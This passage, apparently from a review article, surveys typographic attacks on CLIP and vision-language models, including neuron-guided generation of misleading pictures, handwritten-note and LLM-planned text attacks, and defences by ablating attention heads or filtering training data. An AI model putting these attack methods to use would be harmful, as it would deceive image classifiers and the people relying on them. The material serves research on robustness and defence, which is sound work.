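Here $t$ is CLIP's vector for a class description. They selected the 100 neurons in three late layers whose directions $r_n$ were most closely aligned with $v$ or its opposite, and gave each word $j$ the score

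$$w_j = \sum_n \gamma_{j,n}\,\langle v, r_n\rangle$$

where $\gamma_{j,n}$ is the word's weight in the description of neuron $n$, and the angle brackets stand for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A word scores highly if it features in the descriptions of neurons that push CLIP towards the target class.

The team gave a language model the 25 best words, and it wrote scene descriptions that included the correct object and as many of these words as possible, but not the target. An image generator made 100 pictures from ten of the descriptions, and the team removed any that showed the target or lacked the correct object. They repeated the procedure three times for each pair of classes. CLIP had to choose only between the two classes.

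They compared the result with three other ways of choosing words. One used 100 random neurons. Another used the same procedure but measured each neuron's total effect on the output, by all routes. The third ignored neurons and took the words whose text vectors were most similar to $v$. The table shows the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP:

| Correct class → target class | Random neurons | Total effect | Similar words, no neurons | Full method |
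|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

On average, the full method fooled CLIP with 9.7 pictures in 100, compared with 2.1 for similar words and 0.6 for random neurons. Its lead for birds and frogs is uncertain because the results varied by several pictures between runs. Gandelsman and colleagues also report only five of the 90 possible pairs from the ten classes they used.

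These pictures mostly rely on objects, so they aren't typographic attacks in the usual sense. Some may have contained writing, though, because the instructions to the language model suggested a sign with a place's name as one way to show that place.

This is the cleanest prediction of the four, even though its success rate is much lower than the 36% to 95% for the labels in 2021. A fixed procedure turned the neuron descriptions into pictures, and the results include the failures. One of the comparisons used CLIP's text vectors without any neurons, which shows whether the neurons provided extra information. The 2021 article has no such comparison. The baseball is a more striking example, but Carter and colleagues picked it by eye and did not test it against objects that people had chosen without the map.

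### Whether ordinary testing would have found the same errors

Even a successful prediction might not be very useful if the same error is easier to find another way. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made a broader version of this objection in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of 12 posts from 2023. He argued that there was a large gap between interpretability research and its use in engineering, and that if the research is supposed to make important systems safer, it should be producing tools that help more with real problems.

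Casper proposed testing interpretability tools on errors with known causes. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he discussed a benchmark for whether these tools can find Trojans, which are hidden faults deliberately planted in a network. The researchers know what the fault is, so they can check whether a tool finds it. This avoids the problem with the 2021 result, where people can disagree about whether studying the neurons revealed an error or only explained one.

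In *One Thing to Fool them All* (2021), Casper and his co-authors generated misleading image patches that resembled real things, then used them to design attacks that paste one natural image into another. The baseball on the whale is the same kind of attack, but Casper's team got the ideas for its attacks from images that fooled the network rather than from descriptions of its neurons.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) continue the criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, pointing out that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving this type of research lower priority.

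One reply is that studying a model has purposes other than finding errors. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that AI urgently needs scientific theories, and compares doing without them to epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't settle whether studying neurons is a good way to discover attacks.

Carter and colleagues reply to the criticism more directly. They concede that a different approach would probably be better for finding misleading patches systematically, but say that their maps revealed the patches "before we knew to look for them". A systematic search requires someone to decide what to search for, and researchers would have no reason to test thousands of ordinary objects by pasting them onto photos of whales until they suspected that such objects could trigger unrelated classes.

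The results from Gandelsman and colleagues give a rough idea of how much searching the neurons can save. At their average rates, a tester would need about 10 pictures to find one error with the full method, about 50 with similar words and about 170 with words from random neurons. Generating 170 pictures is easy, so ordinary testing would have found an error for most of these pairs too. The exception is ships and trucks, for which none of the alternatives produced an error in three runs of about 100 pictures.

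The 2021 labels were much easier to find. After Radford suggested writing on pictures, searching through class names was enough to find most of the published texts, and a longer list could have included the rest.

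## Whether the neurons cause the misclassification

Goh and colleagues showed that some of CLIP's neurons respond to writing and that writing changes CLIP's answers. To show that the neurons cause the change, they would have had to switch one off while CLIP classified a photograph of an object with a written label on it, and check whether the correct answer came back. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports no such ablation. Their experiment with emotion words showed only that a neuron can affect a score, so it remains open how much of a written label's effect on a real photograph goes through any particular neuron.

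A prediction can be correct even if the explanation behind it leaves out most of the cause. In the invented example of the dog, "dog" led "piggy bank" by 1.2, and the dollar signs added 1.8 to "piggy bank" through the finance neuron alone. Suppose instead that the finance neuron adds only 0.5, and that several hundred other neurons, each responding weakly to the dollar signs, together add 1.3. A researcher who had looked only at the finance neuron would still correctly predict "piggy bank". But if that neuron were switched off, CLIP would still answer "piggy bank", because the 1.3 from the other neurons is more than the 1.2 lead.

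Later researchers have run many experiments of this kind on CLIP, though mostly on its vision transformers, and mostly on attention heads instead of neurons.

### Separating words from pictures

Joanna Materzyńska, Antonio Torralba and David Bau made an early attempt at a defence in *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (2022). *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes that defence as a learned projection matrix, a fixed table of numbers that multiplies each image vector after CLIP has produced it and leaves the network itself unchanged.

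A projection keeps the part of a vector that lies in certain directions and discards the rest. In the simplified model from earlier, the image vector is $v = a\,u_{\text{object}} + b\,u_{\text{word}}$, with the two directions at right angles. Removing the word direction gives

$$v - \langle v, u_{\text{word}}\rangle\, u_{\text{word}} = a\,u_{\text{object}}$$

so only the object remains, however large $b$ was. Real words point in many directions, so a useful projection has to discard a whole set of them and still keep the directions that distinguish objects.

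Whether such a set exists matters for the neuron-based account. If writing "iPod" on an apple changed the image vector exactly as a picture of an iPod would, no projection could remove the word without also making real iPods harder to recognise. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* credits Materzyńska and colleagues with showing that the written word and the object can be separated. Multimodal neurons respond alike to a thing and its name, so other parts of the image vector must differ between them. But a projection acts on the finished vector, so it can't show which components inside the network encoded the writing.

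Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, intervened inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ records how active each entry is, $\sigma$ is a simple function that sets many of the values to zero, and the remaining symbols are numbers learned in training. Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping $z$ mostly zero. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, as CLIP's neuron for waste containers and necklaces does, and researchers like this method because they hope each dictionary entry will respond to only one thing.

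Joseph and colleagues trained these dictionaries on every layer of ViT-B/32, one of CLIP's vision transformers, and used the entries to steer the model. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* reports that their results are comparable to those of the prefix that Azuma and Matsui trained, but that they did not identify the heads that cause the problem. The comparison relies on published results because the code was not available to rerun.

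An intervention can also stop an attack without changing its cause. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) studied "register neurons", which produce unusually large activations at a few positions of a vision transformer. By changing about 0.02% of the neurons in OpenAI's CLIP, they moved these activations onto the patches that contained text, which hid the text from the rest of the network. Masking the text in the picture cut the attack success rate from 50.5% to 7.6%, and moving the activations worked about as well. But the team used register neurons only to hide the text, so the result doesn't show that these neurons cause typographic attacks. A cause would have to carry information about the text in the unmodified network.

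### Heads that carry text to the class token

Hufe and colleagues searched five OpenCLIP vision transformers for components that do this. They used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and wrote a wrong class name at a random place on each picture. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token's state, one to identify the object and the other to identify the written word.

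Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, rose steeply in the second half and passed 99% at the last layer. Both rose after attention layers and tended to fall after the blocks between them, which process each position separately. Hufe and colleagues therefore focused on attention heads.

They scored each head by how much of its attention went to text. To know where the text was, they added it to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs that had originally contained very little writing. If $A_t(x)$ is the attention a head gives to patch $t$ when it updates the class token for picture $x$, the head's score is

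$$T = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

where the upper sum covers only patches with text and the lower one covers all patches. In ViT-B, the smallest model, most heads showed no preference for the text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network, and the probe for the written word began to improve quickly only after the layers that contained them.

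A head can look at text without affecting the answer, so Hufe and colleagues used the score only to decide which heads to try first:

1. They switched off the highest-scoring head by setting its contribution to the class token to zero. The patches still received the head's output as usual.
2. If accuracy on the mislabelled pictures improved, they left the head off. If not, they restored it.
3. They repeated this with the next head on the list, keeping the earlier ones off.
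4. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures would have fallen by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row that didn't help.

The table shows the results on ImageNet-100. For the last column, a text detector located the writing and a program blurred it, while all the heads stayed on.

| Model | Heads switched off | Ordinary pictures, before → after | Mislabelled pictures, before → after | Mislabelled pictures, text blurred instead |
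|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% |

Switching off these heads raised accuracy on mislabelled pictures by 17 to 22 percentage points and lowered it on ordinary ones by less than one point. This recovered about 72% of the accuracy lost to the labels in four of the models, and about 60% in ViT-G. Much of the labels' effect therefore passes through these heads, but some of it reaches the answer through other parts of the model.

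Blurring the text was a better defence than switching off the heads on every model. When Hufe and colleagues combined the two methods, switching off the heads changed accuracy on the blurred pictures by about one point at most, usually downwards. This suggests that switching off the heads helps by reducing the effect of the writing, because a benefit unrelated to writing should have appeared on the blurred pictures too.

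Hufe and colleagues also varied the heads' influence by degrees. A head divides its attention between the patches and the class token's own position. They fixed the class token's share at a value $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and scaled the patches' shares to add up to $1 - \alpha$. The attack grew weaker as $\alpha$ rose. One head in ViT-B seems to make a similar adjustment by itself, giving more attention to the patches when a picture contains text. It doesn't react only to the experiment's artificial labels, since the ordinary ImageNet pictures that drew more of its attention contained incidental writing such as watermarks.

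Removing the heads also made the models much worse at reading. On IIIT5K, the collection of single words that OpenAI had used to test CLIP's reading, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-bigG's from 74.8% to 54.5% when the models chose from the shorter of two lists of candidate words. This supports the view that the attacks come from CLIP's ability to read, since both depend on many of the same components. It also suggests why the ablation didn't remove the whole effect, since ViT-bigG could still read more than half the words.

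Hufe and colleagues also applied the procedure outside ImageNet, to WhyLesionCLIP, a model that classifies skin lesions. On one set of melanoma pictures, misleading text reduced its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the chosen heads brought it back up to 81.4%.

### What the heads pass on

Bohan Liu, Aidong Zhang and colleagues at the University of Virginia wrote the two 2026 papers on locating these heads. They argue that attention is an unreliable guide, because a head can attend to a patch containing text but pass on other information. They also wanted a method that doesn't require images with known classes, which Hufe and colleagues needed to test each head.

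*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on the heads in the last fifth of each network's layers. Each head had its own encoder, so every dictionary entry belongs to one head. Some entries responded to pictures of one kind of object, such as mallards or film cameras. Others responded to product labels, watermarks and engraved plaques, which have little in common except writing.

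The team used this difference to find the text heads without adding any text or knowing any classes. An entry's Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the pictures that activate the entry most. Pictures of mallards resemble one another, so the entry for mallards scores high, while an entry that responds to writing in unrelated pictures scores low. A head's score is the average over its entries. The team selected heads that scored more than one standard deviation below the average for their layer.

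A second score measures what a head takes from the text. The team added a word along one edge of a picture and asked how a little more attention to each patch would change an entry's activation. If $a_j$ is the head's attention to patch $j$ and $g_j$ is how strongly that patch's content supports the entry, the activation is $b = \sum_j a_j g_j$, and the effect of patch $j$ is

$$a_j\,(g_j - b)$$

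Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a patch with text and 40% to one without, and the patches support the entry with strengths 2 and 0.5. Then $b$ is 1.4, and the effects are 0.36 for the text patch and −0.36 for the other. If both patches supported the entry equally, both effects would be zero, no matter how much attention the text received. The final score compares the positive effects of patches with text to those of patches without it.

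The team then redirected all of the selected heads' attention from the patches to the class token, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$ in the experiment by Hufe and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy for five OpenCLIP models and includes the team's own reruns of two earlier methods. The last row is for ImageNet-100 pictures to which an image-editing model had added text, on neon signs and billboards for example.

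| Test pictures | Unmodified CLIP | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify | Heads chosen by Clarity Score | Heads chosen by text attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 81.5% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| RTA-100 | 55.1% | 63.6% | 66.1% | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs | 45.6% | 67.8% | 63.7% | 82.4% | 75.8% |
| PAINT photographs | 55.1% | 67.8% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
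| Pictures with edited-in text | 57.7% | 70.1% | 71.4% | 75.3% | 76.7% |

The abstract's headline figures are an improvement of up to 46.9% and a loss of up to 1% on ordinary pictures. The 46.9 is in percentage points and comes from one model, ViT-H/14, whose accuracy on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. The smallest gain with the Clarity Score was 6.4 points, for ViT-L/14 on the 110 PAINT photographs, and its margin of error includes zero. The 1% is accurate as an average, but ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points on ordinary pictures. Suppressing a head only when its output is unusually strong for a picture without text reduced that loss to 0.4 points but also weakened the protection.

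Switching off parts of a network at random might also change its answers, so the team tried this with 20 random sets of late heads for each model, each as large as the set chosen by Clarity Score. On pictures with added text, the average effect ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model. Switching off the chosen heads gained between 12.8 and 23.3 points and beat the best random set for every model, though only by 0.2 points for ViT-bigG/14. Random sets also did much more damage than the chosen heads on ordinary pictures, with average losses of 3.9 to 11.6 points. This control, which *Dyslexify* does not include, makes it much harder to attribute the improvement to general disruption.

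The team also tested how well a head's responses predict its effect on the answer, which is close to the question about the 2021 neurons. They suppressed late heads one at a time, measured how much each affected the answer, and compared the result with the head's Clarity Score. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders agreed perfectly, was 0.71 for ViT-B/16 and 0.40 for ViT-H/14. Knowing what activates a head therefore helps predict its effect, but a researcher relying on this alone would often pick the wrong heads in the larger model, and the same could be true of neurons.

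Replacing the words with scrambled letters hardly changed which heads ranked highest by text attribution in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98), and the ranking remained similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The heads seem to respond to anything that looks like writing, whatever it spells. In ViT-B/16, even a blank border identified the important heads almost as well as words did, so some of its heads may respond to borders. CLIP was fairly good at naming the ink colour when Teker and colleagues scrambled the colour words. These findings suggest that the heads pass on whatever writing a picture contains, and that the meaning of the writing determines whether the answer changes.

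### A few heads are enough for much of the effect

The other paper, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, replaces the trained dictionary with random directions. The idea is that, among enough random directions in a head's output, some will overlap with the one that represents writing. If each direction has a chance $p$ of overlapping enough, the number needed to find at least one with probability $P$ is

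$$K \geq \frac{\log(1 - P)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

If $p$ were 1% (an invented figure), we would need to try 459 random directions for a 99% chance of success. A single head's output has far fewer dimensions than the network's full state and carries fewer unrelated concepts, so $p$ is higher and the search is practical. Liu and colleagues computed the same kind of text score for each random direction and averaged the scores for each head. They found the heads in less than a minute per model, using 1,280 pictures.

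Dropping the dictionary didn't make the method clearly worse. Suppressing the selected heads raised average accuracy on RTA-100 from 55.1% to 71.7%. The share of photographs that CLIP classified as the written word fell from 38.0% to 17.4%.

In ViT-H/14, the effect is concentrated in a few heads. With the standard threshold, the method selected 15 heads and raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%. With a stricter threshold, it selected only four of the model's 384 heads but still achieved more than half of that improvement, reaching 66.5%. Selecting 24 heads gave 75.9%, about the same as 15.

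The heads don't all react to the same words, though. The Virginia team's other study gives two examples with ViT-B/16, a boar with the word "cauliflower" and a melon with the word "pot". One head's response covered "cauliflower" but missed "pot", while another covered "pot" and only part of "cauliflower". Someone who had studied only one of these pictures might have misjudged which heads mattered.

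Both studies also tried the method on vision-language models, where the evidence is weaker. On RIO-Bench, a set of questions about pictures with misleading text, switching off heads improved scores by at most about 2.4 points, and InternVL3.5 barely changed. Many of these models pass all the image patches to the language model and have no class token to protect, so a component that causes most of the problem in CLIP may not do so in them.

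### Neurons and heads at different stages

The heads and the 2021 neurons are different parts of different networks, so they need not be rival explanations. The neurons that Goh and colleagues studied are at the end of a ResNet's convolutional layers, where a word and a picture of the same thing can activate the same neuron. The heads are in vision transformers, where they move information about writing from the patches to the class token. Because heads move information and neurons represent it, an attack could depend on both.

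The ResNet versions of CLIP also have attention heads, in the final step that turns the grid of activations into an image vector. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, write the vector as a sum over neurons, heads and positions:

$$y = \sum_n \sum_h \sum_i a_i^h\, z_{i,n}\, W^{n,h}$$

Here $z_{i,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$, $a_i^h$ is the attention that head $h$ gives that position, and $W^{n,h}$ is the direction in which the neuron moves the image vector through that head. A neuron that responds to dollar signs can affect the answer only through these heads, and each head can move the image vector in a different direction.

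The argument from neurons treats each neuron as having a fixed weight for each class. Bu and Gandelsman tested that assumption on RN50x16, a larger relative of the 2021 model. ImageNet accuracy dropped from 70.7% to 66.9% when they allowed each neuron only one direction, but it didn't drop when they allowed each combination of neuron and head its own direction. A fixed weight is therefore a reasonable approximation, though a neuron can have somewhat different effects through different heads. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head was strongest for clothing with butterflies on it.

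Some neurons in vision transformers also affect the image vector through attention heads in later layers. Gandelsman and colleagues measured this effect for each neuron when they used neuron descriptions to generate misleading pictures. It is therefore plausible that a transformer recognises a word partly in its neurons before the text heads pass the result to the class token, but none of the studies of text heads traces a particular word along that whole route.

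The two accounts would conflict, for example, if a transformer's attention heads could carry enough text to change the answer without any multimodal neurons. Goh and colleagues' claim that the attacks work only on models with such neurons would then be wrong. The experiments on heads don't test this, because ablating a head shows that text passes through it but not what form the text is in at that point.

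The evidence on heads also doesn't directly apply to the ResNets. In a vision transformer, switching off the text heads leaves many others to carry information about the object. In a ResNet, the final attention step combines information from all positions into one that starts as the average of the others. Some information about the writing is therefore mixed in before any head computes its attention.

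### The missing test on RN50x4

No known published experiment measures how switching off multimodal neurons in RN50x4, the model Goh and colleagues attacked, affects typographic attacks. The closest is Bu and Gandelsman's work on the larger models RN50x16 and RN50x64. They replaced the contributions of less important neurons, or combinations of neurons and heads, with their average values and measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they kept only the most important 20% of the combinations, accuracy fell by about five percentage points.

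Accuracy was nearly 38 points lower when keeping the top 10% of whole neurons than when keeping the top 10% of combinations. ImageNet classification in this network therefore depends on far more than a few important neurons. But this ranking covers all 1,000 classes together, and a single class such as "piggy bank" could still depend mostly on one or two neurons.

The missing test would be fairly simple. A researcher could take photographs on which three dollar signs had changed the answer to "piggy bank", reset the finance neuron to its activation on the same photographs without the writing, and count how often the original answer returned. With a linear probe, the researcher could calculate the neuron's contribution without resetting it, because each class score is a weighted sum of activations. The contribution is the neuron's increase in activation multiplied by the difference between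 its weights for the two classes. Dividing this by the sum of all neurons' contributions gives the neuron's share of the change.

To make the result convincing, the researcher would also need to reset other neurons with similarly large weights and check that resetting the finance neuron didn't change how CLIP classified ordinary photographs. If resetting the finance neuron usually restored the original answer and resetting the others didn't, OpenAI's explanation that the attack works by "forcing the finance neuron to fire" would be largely correct. If CLIP usually still answered "piggy bank" after the finance neuron was reset, that neuron would have been a useful clue, but the effect would have mostly gone through other neurons.

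## Which models written labels still mislead

Goh and colleagues limited their claim about typographic attacks to models with multimodal neurons, but they reported attacks only on CLIP. Researchers have since tried written labels on more than a hundred other models. In the large comparisons, they did not inspect the models' neurons beforehand, so the results show how widely the attacks work but only indirectly test whether they depend on multimodal neurons.

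### Handwritten notes and 99 models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test so far. It has 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase written on it. Nine people took the photographs on nine different phones, in homes, in shops and on streets. They cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, some of them relevant to self-driving cars, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". RTA-100, previously the largest collection of this kind, has almost as many photographs but only 100 kinds of object and 100 words.

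Westerhoff and colleagues made two more versions of every photograph. In one, they painted over the word in the note's colour, leaving a blank note. In the other, they put the word back in a computer font. The blank note covers the same part of the scene as the written one, so any difference between a model's answers to the two must come from the writing.

They tested 99 models that, like CLIP, compare images with text. Each model had to choose between two descriptions, one naming the object and one naming the written word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a wrong answer always means the model chose the written word. The results are therefore easier to interpret than the 2021 success rates, but the two are not comparable because the 2021 classifier chose among 1,000 classes.

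Handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the computer font lowered it by 36. (Later papers sometimes quote the first figure as "26%", but it is the difference between two accuracies.) The table shows some of the models:

| Image network | Training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Word in computer font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | OpenAI | 98.2% | 32.9% | 26.4% |
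| ViT-L/14, larger input | OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, filtered by caption | 98.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |

RN50x4, the model that Goh and colleagues attacked in 2021, classified 67% of the photographs by the handwritten word rather than the object. Of the 99 models, only the larger RN50x64 did worse. OpenAI's original models did badly at every size, so Goh and colleagues had attacked some of the most easily misled models of this type. Their attacks would probably have succeeded less often on most later models.

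In tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, digital text changed the answer for an average of 495 photographs and handwriting for 359, among the models that did well on the blank notes. Digital text also worked on 95% of the photographs where handwriting did, so it is good at identifying which photographs are vulnerable but exaggerates how many there are. These results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that digital text is as effective as handwriting and can stand in for it in research. The 2021 figures may be exaggerated too, since the automated test also used digital text, and repeated the word eight times.

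The network's design makes some difference. OpenAI's vision transformers scored an average of 43.6% on the handwritten notes, and its ResNets 35.8%. Most of that gap comes from ViT-B/32, which cuts the picture into unusually large patches; without it, the transformers average 37.9%. Smaller patches generally make a model easier to mislead, perhaps because they preserve the shapes of the letters better. Six training sets were used to train both a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-B/16, and in five of those pairs the ViT-B/32 did better.

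SigLIP, which uses a different training objective, averaged 75.8% accuracy compared with 69.0% for CLIP-style training on the same data, although each average covers only two models. Its successor SigLIP-2 did worse than CLIP when Teker and colleagues asked about the colour of the ink, so a model that is better at ignoring a note beside an object isn't necessarily better at ignoring words in general. Accuracy had no clear relation to the number of parameters, but it fell when the note filled more of the picture.

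### What the training data contributes

The choice of training data can matter more than the model's design. Westerhoff and colleagues compared several ViT-B/16 models from the same training programme that differed in how their developers had selected pictures and captions from CommonPool, a large web collection. All scored about 98% on the blank notes. On the handwritten ones, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 88.7%, and the one trained on pairs whose captions mentioned ImageNet classes scored 91.8%. A third model, trained only on pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had rated as good matches, scored 71.2%.

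Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this last filter passes the filtering model's weakness on to the model trained on the filtered data. A likely reason is that CLIP gives a high score to a picture of a sign when the caption repeats the sign's words. The filter would keep many such pairs, and the new model would learn to match pictures with captions by reading the text in the pictures.

Two studies from 2023 had already blamed this kind of data. In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found text in about 40% of the pictures in Apple's collection of 1.1 billion image-caption pairs. Ordinary CLIP models had a lower training error on batches from the full collection than on batches whose pictures contained no text, apparently because writing in a picture made the right caption easier to find. Estimating in February 2021 how strongly a written word would compete with an object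 would have required this kind of information.

Cao and colleagues then trained the same network, a ViT-B/16, on four versions of the data. Each training run had 340,000 steps with about 32,000 pairs per step, so all four models saw the same number of examples. The versions were:

- All 1.1 billion pairs.
- A random 0.7 billion of them.
- The 0.7 billion pairs without text in the picture.
- All 1.1 billion pairs, with the text blurred until a person could not read it.

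To test the models, they built ImageNet-Atr by drawing a wrong class name at a random place on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They chose the name of the class that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 most often confused with the correct one. This makes the test harder than using random words would, for the same reason that Wang and colleagues' pairing by similarity worked well.

The ordinary model scored 35.7% on ImageNet-Atr, and the model trained without pictures containing detected text scored 68.8%. The second model scored 70.8% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, only two points higher and the best of the four models. Blurring the text also helped, but much less than removing the pictures. Because the network and the amount of training were the same, this is strong evidence that CLIP's weakness comes largely from its training data rather than its design.

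Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have lost the ability to read, but they argue that reading is a separate problem that a separate program should handle. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) examined the captions as well as the pictures. It compared training sets selected by whether the picture contains text, by how much of the caption also appears in the picture, and by how CLIP's score for a picture and caption changes when the text is removed from the picture. The overlap between caption and picture matters because CLIP can use writing as a shortcut only if the caption repeats it.

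Most developers did not follow the advice to leave reading to another program, because people want to ask models about documents, charts and road signs. More recent work tries to keep the model's ability to read and control when the model uses it. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture. The baseline models scored 48.31% on ImageNet pictures that each had a sticker in the middle naming a wrong class. Adding the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?" raised the new encoder's accuracy significantly. This instruction changes the image vector, whereas Defense-Prefix could change only the description that CLIP compares with the picture.

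### Models that answer questions

A vision-language model feeds an image encoder's output to a language model, which answers in words. A user can therefore ask what object is in the picture. This removes some of the ambiguity that Shah and Branwen complained about, because "iPod" is clearly a wrong answer to that question.

The first systematic tests appeared in two 2024 papers. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* tried prompts that asked a model to describe the picture before answering. The description was meant to draw the model's attention away from the misleading word. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* tested GPT-4V and three open models. It had a vision-language model propose the misleading text, either a class name or a longer description, instead of choosing a wrong class at random.

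Westerhoff and colleagues showed their sticky notes to 12 vision-language models, asked "What entity is depicted in the image?", and offered the object and the written word as the two possible answers. The results for ten of the models were:

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
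| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The LLaVA models all use the larger-input version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as their image encoder. On its own, that encoder chose the right description for only 33.9% of the labelled photographs, but LLaVA 34B got 84.9% of them right. The encoder's output must therefore contain much information about the object, even when CLIP's comparison with captions favours the written word. This supports Shah's suspicion that CLIP's answer "iPod" doesn't show that it failed to detect the apple.

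Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the weakness of the smaller LLaVA models to the encoder, and the improvement in the larger ones to the language model. They tested the first claim by training LLaVA with a different encoder. On its own, the new encoder lost 25 percentage points of accuracy to the handwritten notes, compared with 65 for the original encoder. But the new LLaVA did no better than the original on the labelled photographs, and it did worse on other tests. So replacing the encoder isn't enough to remove the weakness, which suggests that the encoder isn't its only source.

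The claim that larger language models help also has exceptions. Gemma 12B did worse than Gemma 4B, and Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters did worse than LLaVA with 34 billion. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, but their developers do not publish their size, so it is unclear whether size explains their scores.

Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt made almost no difference.

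### When to read and when to ignore

A model could get every sticky-note test right by ignoring all text, but then it couldn't read a menu. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, built RIO-Bench from matched versions of the same scene, with some questions that require reading the text and others that require ignoring it. Because the scene stays the same, a model can't do well on both by following a fixed rule about text. The researchers found that neither recent vision-language models nor existing defences resisted misleading text while still reading well. They also trained their own defence on these pairs to teach a model when to use the text.

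*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* reports scores for newer open models on the RIO-Bench questions with misleading text. Without any defence, the three Qwen3-VL models scored between 63% and 70%, the two InternVL3.5 models 53% and 58%, and the two Gemma 3 models 44% and 48%. Size again had no consistent effect. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters outscored the version with 30 billion, and the smaller InternVL3.5 model outscored the larger one. These scores also include questions the models would have got wrong without misleading text, so they don't measure the effect of the text alone.

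### Words chosen to mislead

The sticky notes are a mild test in one respect, because Westerhoff and colleagues deliberately chose words unrelated to the objects. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested four vision-language models on the same photographs and on two sets with more carefully chosen text. In SceneTAP, a language model plans what the text should say and where to put it, so that it looks natural in the scene. The other set uses the self-generated attacks from 2024. The table shows how often the models still answered correctly:

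| Model | Sticky notes | SceneTAP | Self-generated text | Self-generated text, with QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% | 54.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% | 76.7% |

GPT-4.1-mini would look almost immune if it were tested only on the sticky notes. The gains in the last column show that the wording of the text accounts for much of the gap between 99% and 55%, because QuISE changes only the text in the picture. Wording doesn't account for the whole gap, since the sets also differ in how difficult their questions are.

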